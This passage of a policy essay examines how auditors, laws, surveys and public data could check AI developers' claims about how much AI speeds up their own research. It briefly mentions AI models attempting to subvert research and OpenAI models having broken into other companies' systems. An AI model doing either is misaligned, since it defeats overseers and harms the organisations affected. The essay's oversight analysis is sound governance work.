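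Credit for ideas is much harder to check. Suppose a researcher mentions a hunch to a colleague over lunch, asks Claude for ten ways to test it, picks the seventh and corrects a flaw in it. The logs contain Claude's ten suggestions but not the lunch conversation, so a reviewer who relied on the logs might give Claude too much credit. In an interview, the researcher might remember the hunch and the correction better than the other nine suggestions. Even a complete record might not settle how to divide the credit, because the advance could have required both the researcher and Claude.

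Reviewers with access to a company's records still can't tell how the company would have done without its staff, or without AI. The company could run an experiment, but METR found that programmers in its second trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The company could forbid this, but that would slow down its research. It would still learn more about particular projects than about the company as a whole.

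In its autumn assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that the pace on Anthropic's combined index of test results was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

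METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It was much less sure of AI's contribution, guessing that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's example of dramatic acceleration is AI doubling the pace. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. The same calculation gives 1.4 times at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.4 times at the upper end, so even after eleven weeks of privileged access, the evidence did not settle whether AI had doubled the pace.

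Reviewers can more easily check whether a company's public statements match its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

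The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the company thought it might be to its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed that threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have known that the private version was worded differently. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and not stopping it from disagreeing in public.

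### Four levels of audit

Readers need to know how thorough an outside review was to decide how far to rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. The paper's own cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
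| 2: moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; all models, and any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
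| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They thought the third and fourth might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

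METR's autumn assessment resembled a level 2 audit in its length and its use of interviews and internal records. Level 2 matters most for developers' incentives because auditors at that level could catch a company that publishes only its most convenient results. They would need level 3 or 4 to catch one determined to lie. More access would not necessarily correct an honest mistake, because auditors could trust the same flawed survey the company does.

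Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors can be right about one model but wrong about the company. This is a particular danger with research automation, because customers may never see the model that does the most research. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it divides its computing power. Records of that division would also help show how much progress came from more chips and how much came from AI's work.

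Their proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction, so it fits research automation imperfectly. Auditors would presumably reach research automation through the developer's own safety framework, and would then have to use whatever threshold the developer had chosen. They could confirm that the developer had followed its rule, but not judge whether the rule was good.

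The proposal's supporters also have a stake in it. Brundage founded AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026), and several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that might carry them out. Their estimates of costs and dates may therefore be optimistic, but the shortage they describe is real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

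### What made auditors more honest in Gujarat

Strict rules do not guarantee that auditors are independent. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

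*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

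Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, they reported only 7% of readings as above the limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, low enough to show that a plant complied but not so low that they looked suspicious.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from selecting more honest firms. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

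Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the package contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the payment helped, but they did not test it separately. Some false reporting continued.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that AI developers should not choose their own reviewers. METR takes no fee for its assessments, so it already avoids the worst feature of the old system, but a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back. A central body could remove this pressure by assigning reviewers at random, though it would need enough reviewers to choose from. More than thirty audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, while very few organisations could review a frontier developer.

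Repeat checks would work well for claims that depend on counting. A second team could recount a sample of survey answers or retrace the authorship of a few hundred lines of code, and whoever paid the reviewers could reward them for accuracy. This wouldn't work for uplift, because there is no independent measurement to compare with the reviewer's estimate.

### Surveys that the company does not run

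A third party could also survey a developer's staff. METR has surveyed technical workers from many organisations and checked whether their answers were consistent. For a survey within one developer, the company would supply a list of its research staff, and the third party would draw the sample, ask the questions, keep the names confidential and publish the totals. The third party could also conduct any follow-up interviews.

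This would have avoided several problems with the Opus 4.6 survey. Staff would not have had to tell their employer that a model could do a colleague's job, and Anthropic could not have followed up only with people who gave worrying answers. If several developers agreed to the same questions in the same month, readers could also compare them. The companies might resist that, since METR carefully avoided such comparisons in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

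A confidential survey run by a third party could not make staff better at judging their own productivity. It also wouldn't remove every motive to slant an answer, since employees who own shares gain when investors are impressed. The company would have to encourage staff to take part and let them discuss unreleased models, because otherwise few might answer. If a company won't agree to this, it could run the survey itself and have every answer sent automatically to the reviewer before anyone at the company reads it.

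### Secrets, cost and staff privacy

Developers' most serious objection to outside review is that it could expose their secrets. A full explanation of why Anthropic's research had sped up might help rivals speed up theirs. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and that companies may worry about information spreading through a shared auditor.

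Reviewers can also be hacked. In March 2026 an intruder stole a key from METR that gave access to AI models and used about $600,000 worth of computing on them. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weaknesses. A flaw had left some sensitive model outputs exposed, although METR (2026) believes the attackers did not find them. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones.

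Companies considering a merger manage similar risks by letting "clean teams" study confidential information and keeping those teams out of decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. Software can also let auditors analyse a system without either side revealing confidential material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

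METR (2026) describes its own precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality, background checks for new staff and animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. Under the same policy, staff should not use unpublished information when commenting on developers. A researcher who knew from such information that a company's published figure was misleading would therefore presumably have to wait for an official report, and the company might redact the evidence from it.

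A developer has good reason to keep a new training method secret, but it could publish a survey's wording and the number of people who gave each answer without giving its rivals much help.

Cost is a weaker objection. An audit at the second level might cost about $1 million, which is trivial for a leading developer. METR's autumn assessment took roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. The time of the developer's own senior researchers may be harder to spare, since only they can explain many of the records. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in a company's claims but says they do not replace internal safety processes. That is true, but a company can keep those processes and still let outsiders check the figures it publishes.

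Staff privacy is hard to protect during an outside review. To find out where an idea came from, a reviewer might have to read employees' messages, including complaints about colleagues and reports of failed experiments. Managers might later use the same records to judge performance. The reviewer could remove names, study a random sample of projects and publish only totals, but everyone at the company may still know which three people worked on a famous advance. Asking for employees' consent would protect them better, but the records of those who refused might have changed the result.

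## Can law make developers report truthfully?

METR reviews Anthropic by agreement, so the company can redact evidence or decline the next review. A law could remove both options and penalize false answers. US law already gives investors and customers some protection against exaggeration, which in this case mostly means claims that AI does more of the research than it really does. Newer safety laws target developers that play down danger, mostly by understating automation. Neither kind of law requires a developer to publish how much of its research is done by AI.

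### Misleading investors and customers

US securities law prohibits misleading investors about anything material. Broadly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts consider both its probability and its size, under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). If there is a one-in-ten chance that a developer's AI will take over its research within two years, and this would triple the company's value, the possibility raises the company's expected value by 20%. Evidence about it is therefore probably material, even though the event is unlikely.

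Companies have more freedom with forecasts than with facts. A 1995 law protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code was a forecast, but his later remark that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic described the present, which the law does not protect. The law also excludes forecasts made in initial public offerings, although courts often protect those too if they come with specific warnings.

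An honest opinion can still be misleading. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis of its opinion that a reasonable investor would need. A developer that tells investors it believes AI has made its staff four times as productive could be liable if it doesn't add that the figure came from a staff survey and that it thought the true gain was lower.

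The rules are strictest for the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Buyers can recover losses from the company for a material error in this document even if the error was honest. For a remark at a conference, they generally have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless. Executives therefore have a legal reason to be more careful in the filing than at a conference.

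Developers have a legal reason to be vague. Courts usually dismiss complaints about statements like "AI is transforming our research", reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A lawyer worried about "80% of our code" can avoid the problem by changing it to "much of our code", which tells investors less.

Customers have separate protection. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that makes factual claims in its advertising without evidence. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that advertised its model as a replacement for a junior researcher would also need evidence.

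Securities law can also apply to understatement. In the 1988 case, Basic had denied it was in merger talks, and the people who sued had sold their shares too cheaply as a result. Shareholders of a listed AI developer could make a similar complaint if it hid how much of its research was done by AI. But they could recover only their own financial losses, and someone whom the developer had put in danger would have no claim under these rules.

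### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the company's application to sell shares on Nasdaq. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff can demand clearer wording, but they don't inspect the company's code to see who wrote it. The main pressure for accuracy comes from possible lawsuits.

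LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline, that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code, from the filing. In its June essay, Anthropic had put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80%. The share may have risen since then. But "Claude's code" could also mean something narrower than the company's whole codebase, or broader than merged code, like the 90% that Anthropic's leaders had estimated by including scripts and experiments. An investor who didn't know what each figure measured could mistake a difference in definition for an increase.

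The change in emphasis on self-improvement is more striking. The essay called the stage at which AI builds and trains its own successors "closing the loop", dated it "20XX?" and said, "We are not there yet". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

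The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Such warnings hurt a company less in a filing than elsewhere, because they help protect it if investors later sue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended version added text about AI safety. The company later filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

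The essay and the filing don't contradict each other on the facts, since both treat self-improvement as something Anthropic has not yet achieved. The essay presents it mainly as something society may need to slow down, while the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, presents it as something the company must not miss. Anthropic may sincerely believe both. Securities law lets a company stress the danger to one audience and the opportunity to another, as long as neither account is misleading.

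But a developer's business plan affects what counts as material. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to Rijo. If its success depends on automating AI research, investors need to know how much AI is already speeding up that research, and the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of this. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR read, included a much more useful figure, a central estimate that AI had slightly less than doubled the pace of research.

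### Safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Safety-transparency laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply from 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

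The table compares three of them.

| | Internal use of models | False or misleading statements | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework must cover it, and the developer regularly sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation, for statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law |
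| New York, RAISE Act | The framework must cover it | Up to $1 million for a first violation | The state's general labour law protects staff who report illegal or dangerous activity |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, but a model used only outside the EU may escape | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher, for misleading answers to a formal request | EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |

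None of the three requires a developer to report how much of its research AI does. The EU code comes closest. It tells signatories to consider the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, but it doesn't require them to publish measurements of that ability's effects. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the EU code and SB 53 did little to reveal such measurements. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) reached the same conclusion about SB 53 and the RAISE Act later that year. It added that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into other companies' systems.

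California's ban on misleading statements would probably still apply if a developer published a report on the catastrophic risks of automated research and lied in it about the pace of progress. The ban usually wouldn't cover a claim about the share of code that AI writes, because such a claim isn't about catastrophic risk.

The ban also exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would probably qualify. Its public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress might also qualify, since it matched the company's best estimate. The exemption is sensible, because a developer that feared a fine for every wrong estimate would publish fewer of them, but it leaves developers a lot of room to choose wording that suits them.

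The US fines are tiny for companies of this size. Rijo puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be roughly $2 billion for a company with that much revenue in every quarter of a year. That is a serious threat, but it applies only to answers to the regulator's questions, and the regulator must think to ask how much of the research AI does.

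Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its framework may have to look at how the developer decided that a model had not crossed a threshold for AI research. That would make it riskier for the developer to claim falsely that a model was below the threshold. But the auditor would still have to apply the developer's own threshold, even if that threshold is lenient.

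### Who can report a false figure?

Regulators and auditors will often depend on employees to tell them where to look. At both Presto and Nate, someone at the company knew the claimed automation rate was false and told colleagues.

US law offers employees more for reporting overstated automation than understated automation. An employee whose company overstates automation to investors can report it to the SEC and, if the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. An employee who reports understated automation under SB 53 is protected from retaliation but gets no reward. That protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and they need reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

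An engineer who doesn't work on safety, and doesn't believe a catastrophe is likely, might discover that the claim "AI does little of our research" in a safety report rests on data the company knows to be wrong. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so staff may stay silent about worrying but legal conduct. IFP supports a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would also protect reports of dangers to public safety, public health or national security.

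A legal duty to report automation accurately would help an engineer who exposes misreporting, even without a new whistleblower law. The misreporting would be illegal, so existing protections for people who report illegal conduct would be more likely to apply.

### Requiring companies to report automation

Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of reporting, with sensitive details going to the government and more general information to the public. They list indicators a developer could report, including how it divides its research budget, how often people intervene in AI's work, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. But the experts at their workshop disagreed about how much of this should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and worried that a strict mandate would give lawyers more control over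 what companies shared.

Chan and colleagues, at the research organisation GovAI, recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They think four measures are promising for this: how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Several of these would be useful to rivals, so companies rarely publish them.

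Totals would protect companies less than they seem to, because there are few frontier developers. If three companies reported and a government published the sum, each could subtract its own figure to get the combined figure for the other two. A total could also hide the most important case, such as when AI designs 10% of the experiments at three companies and 90% at a fourth. If all four were the same size, the industry-wide figure would be an unremarkable 30%.

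IFP wants companies to publish similar information but does not want the law to force them. It would limit legal mandates to how developers manage risks, report incidents, treat whistleblowers and specify their models' behaviour. This compromise is uncomfortable because IFP argues that the public interest in each company's use of automation outweighs commercial secrecy, yet it would let the company decide what to publish. The best defence of its position is that the measures are immature, and a law passed now might lock in a bad one for years.

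One of the federal bills IFP discusses, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes close to a direct duty. It would require a report about an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The word "unprompted" could mean that companies have to report almost nothing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic give their agents tasks, so a company could argue that nearly all the acceleration those researchers have reported was prompted.

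OpenAI goes further than IFP by calling for compulsory public tracking of progress towards self-improving AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants governments to make safety frameworks compulsory and have outside auditors, agencies or international bodies enforce them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI could consistently favour publication while disliking a particular state's audit rules. But publication without audits would leave it free to measure its own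 progress, as it does now.

### Gaming, racing and secrecy

Any measure that triggers regulation gives companies a reason to manipulate it. One possible measure is computing's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues expect to rise as AI replaces human work. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else would report 80%. That figure could change even if everyone's work stayed the same. It would fall to 71% if the company reclassified $3 billion of the computing as product development, or rise to 86% if its computing became 50% more expensive.

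Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures and having outsiders collect some of the data under standard rules. That would make manipulation harder, because a company that moved spending out of its research budget would also have to explain why its agents' logs showed no fall in research work. Some manipulation would still be possible, as it is with financial accounts, but investors are better off with imperfect accounts than with whichever numbers each company prefers.

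The risk of encouraging a race is harder to judge. IFP believes that the leading companies in the US and China already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would reveal little. But a rival might speed up merely because it learns that AI has doubled another company's pace of research, even if it doesn't learn how. Rivals already hear executives say that AI writes nearly all their code, though, and if those claims make companies race, an accurate and less dramatic figure might calm them down.

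Confidential reports would reduce the danger of a race, but the public would have to trust the government to read them properly and act on them. This is a real drawback because officials may themselves want their country's companies to move fast. A government could publish the definitions, the names of the companies that reported and any penalties for false reports, while keeping the most sensitive figures private for a fixed period. Companies would then know that readers could eventually check those figures.

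### One sworn set of figures

Giving investors, regulators and the public the same figures would partly restore the discipline that a public statement can impose in the two-audience model. US tax law contains a small precedent. A company that lowers its tax by counting its newest inventory as sold first must generally do the same in its reports to shareholders. But the rule is narrow, and companies legally depreciate their machines one way for tax and another for shareholders.

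Suppose a developer would gain $5 billion from investors if they believed AI did most of its research, and lose $3 billion to regulation if regulators believed the same. The table shows what the developer would gain by lying, compared with telling everyone the truth.

| The truth | Separate statements | One statement for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People do most of the research | $5 billion, by overstating automation to investors | $2 billion, by overstating it to everyone |
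| AI does most of the research | $3 billion, by understating automation to regulators | Nothing, because understating it to everyone would lose $2 billion |

A single statement reduces the temptation to lie in both cases but removes it in only one, so a penalty is needed in the other. If a false statement had a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would need to exceed $50 billion to deter the lie to investors when statements are separate, and $20 billion when there is only one. At a 50% chance of discovery, a penalty of just over $4 billion would deter the lie in a single statement. These numbers are invented, but they show why a $1 million fine would not be enough and why better detection matters as much as larger fines.

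An executive should swear to the facts behind an estimate, not to the estimate itself. The company could certify how many merged lines of code it traced to AI, what each survey question was and how many people gave each answer, how much computing power went to experiments that AI designed, and how often staff approved agents' recommendations unchanged. It would then give its estimates of uplift and of the progress multiplier as ranges, explain the method and disclose any internal estimate that differed materially. Lying about a count would be an offence, but an honest estimate that later proved wrong would not be. If it were, lawyers would presumably insist on ranges too wide to be useful.

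Investors might still look only at the share of code, and regulators only at the progress multiplier. The law could therefore require any company that cites a certified figure in an advertisement, share offering or safety report to give the progress multiplier as well. Executives could still say that AI was transforming their research, and they might make such vague claims more often if they had to include an inconvenient number with every precise one.

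The proposal would not correct honest mistakes either, since a company can truthfully swear that its staff gave certain survey answers even if those answers are wrong. It would also bind only companies subject to the law, so a US developer could reasonably object to publishing figures that its Chinese competitors keep secret. That objection is stronger against publishing how a company divides its computing power than against publishing the wording and results of a staff survey. Lawmakers could start with the survey, the count of merged code and the estimated progress multiplier, which Anthropic has already voluntarily reported in some form.

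## What can outsiders check without the developer's help?

No law yet requires developers to swear to their automation figures, but outsiders can examine evidence that developers didn't produce to persuade anyone, including their hiring, their spending on computing power and the performance of their released models. Some of this evidence is expensive to fake, unlike a public statement. To support a false claim that people remain essential, a company would have to pay the salaries of researchers it doesn't need.

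### Hiring and pay

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many researchers each developer employs, how senior they are and which teams they work in. They would exclude business and legal staff and those who build products on top of existing models. Outsiders can estimate some of this from public sources such as LinkedIn, although OpenAI and Anthropic make it harder by giving many engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff".

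A falling headcount could mean that a few people with AI can now do the work of many. But a rising headcount doesn't rule out automation, because people can become more valuable when AI does the rest of the work. In the ten-step project, AI cut the time from eighteen days to nine. A researcher who works 250 days a year could finish about 14 such projects without AI and 28 with it. If each project is worth $50,000 and the researcher costs $1 million a year, the company loses $300,000 a year on the hire without AI and gains $400,000 with it. With AI, the company should therefore hire more people, even though AI performs 90% of the steps. If AI then learns to do the last step just as well, another researcher adds nothing, and hiring could stop suddenly.

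High pay is also an ambiguous sign of how much a developer needs human researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was competing for his employees, so the figure deserves some caution. Even if it is accurate, the offer would be weak evidence about whether Meta needs its next hundred recruits, because it might sensibly pay that much for someone whose judgement decides how well it uses billions of dollars' worth of chips.

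Chan and colleagues think a widening gap between the best and the average researcher could be a sign that AI tools have become powerful, because some people use them much better than others. Salaries are one way to estimate that gap, but a bidding war for a few famous researchers would also widen the gap in salaries, with or without AI.

The clearest evidence of automation would be a developer whose research staff shrinks for a year or more while its computing power, revenue and output of new models keep growing. A shortage of money would normally slow that growth. The evidence would be stronger if the cuts fell on the work that agents do best. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, so a company that was automating its research would probably stop hiring people for monitoring first. Even then, the staff might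 have shrunk because the company changed its strategy or lost people to a competitor.

Job advertisements are easier to manipulate than headcount, because a company can leave one online without intending to fill the post. Keeping unnecessary staff costs more, but a leading developer could afford it. Five hundred unneeded researchers at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company probably wouldn't spend that just to look dependent on people, but it might delay redundancies for a year to avoid alarming its staff and the public.

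### Where the computing power goes

Chan and colleagues also want to know how developers divide their computing power between training, experiments, customers and their own agents. If agents are taking over research, a growing share should go to running models inside the company. A growing company uses more computing power for everything, so internal use has to be compared with customers' use. Suppose the amount used by the company's own agents triples from 2 units to 6. If the amount used by customers also triples, from 20 units to 60, the company may just have grown. If it rises only to 30, the company has shifted towards using AI internally.

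The shift could mislead in either direction. A developer that makes its agents twice as efficient can get the same work from half the computing power, so the agents' share would fall even though automation had not. Agents that waste time on failed attempts would raise their share. A rush of customers could also force a company to take chips from its researchers.

Outsiders can estimate the division between human researchers and AI only roughly from what companies spend. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing how much computing power their largest training runs used. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring", but one of the most informative public figures came from OpenAI itself. It reported that its median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, which is about $150,000 over 250 working days at customer prices. OpenAI's own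 cost is presumably lower.

Computing's share of research spending should also rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. Outsiders can start with financial accounts, especially now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares, but companies need not report computing for research separately from computing for products.

Computing's share of research spending probably exaggerates automation at present, because the cost of training a frontier model has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a company spends $500 million on computing for research and $500 million on researchers. If its computing bill grows 3.5-fold and its wage bill doubles, computing's share rises from 50% to about 64%, even if AI systems did none of the research. Knowing how much of the computing went to AI agents would help to separate automation from rising training costs.

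Headcount and spending are also weak warnings, because they reflect automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace. If AI then learned that task, progress could speed up dramatically while headcount and spending barely changed.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

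If AI is doing much more of the research, we might expect models to improve faster. One measure of improvement is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data, one before February 2026 and one after. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall more in nine months than it did in the four years from 2022 to 2025.

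These losses are logarithms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next fragment of text. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and was now falling by about 14% a year, although the faster rate covers only a few months.

It doesn't show who or what caused the change. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that people could have caused most of it. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Within a few months, the company could have fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated and caught up on computing power.

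Yearly changes in a model's loss could mislead outsiders about the pace of research. Suppose researchers make discoveries each year that would lower the loss by 0.05, but the company can't put them into a model until the third year. The loss would stay flat for two years and then fall by 0.15, even though the researchers had worked at the same pace throughout.

gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the one to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. That criticism seems fair, since the explanation fits the timing and doesn't require AI to have done anything new. The next year of data should help to test it. A company that was catching up should slow down again once it has used its backlog, while a company whose AI was improving its own successors should keep up the pace or accelerate further.

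Better data could also explain some of the fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that improvements in data had made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was tiny by the standards of frontier training. Knowing that better data caused a gain also wouldn't show who or what was responsible, since a company can buy data from human experts, have its staff filter the data it already has, or use AI to generate more.

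Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). If those scores are on Epoch AI's capability index, as they appear to be, the 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

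The main problem is that the losses still come from the company, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the raw models nor the private code. If that code includes some written by OpenAI's models, later models might predict it unusually well because they resemble the models that wrote it. Using only code written by people would avoid this problem.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the losses gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But that drawback is separate from whatever OpenAI would risk by falsifying the figures. OpenAI also had less reason than usual to worry about two audiences wanting different answers, because a steep fall in loss impresses investors and also supports Pachocki's argument that developers need shared limits on how fast they advance.

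Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered in December by publishing his company's curve. Kaplan (2026) also noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share this kind of data. With curves from two companies, an outsider can check whether both bend at the same time. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be something within each company than something that affects the whole industry, such as the price of chips.

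### Dating the acceleration from public tests

Outsiders can make a similar comparison by testing released models. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth measure combined results from a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because developers hadn't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of problem. So even outsiders can get different answers about the pace of progress by choosing different tests.

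Public scores suggest another explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, separates the scores by developer. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025.

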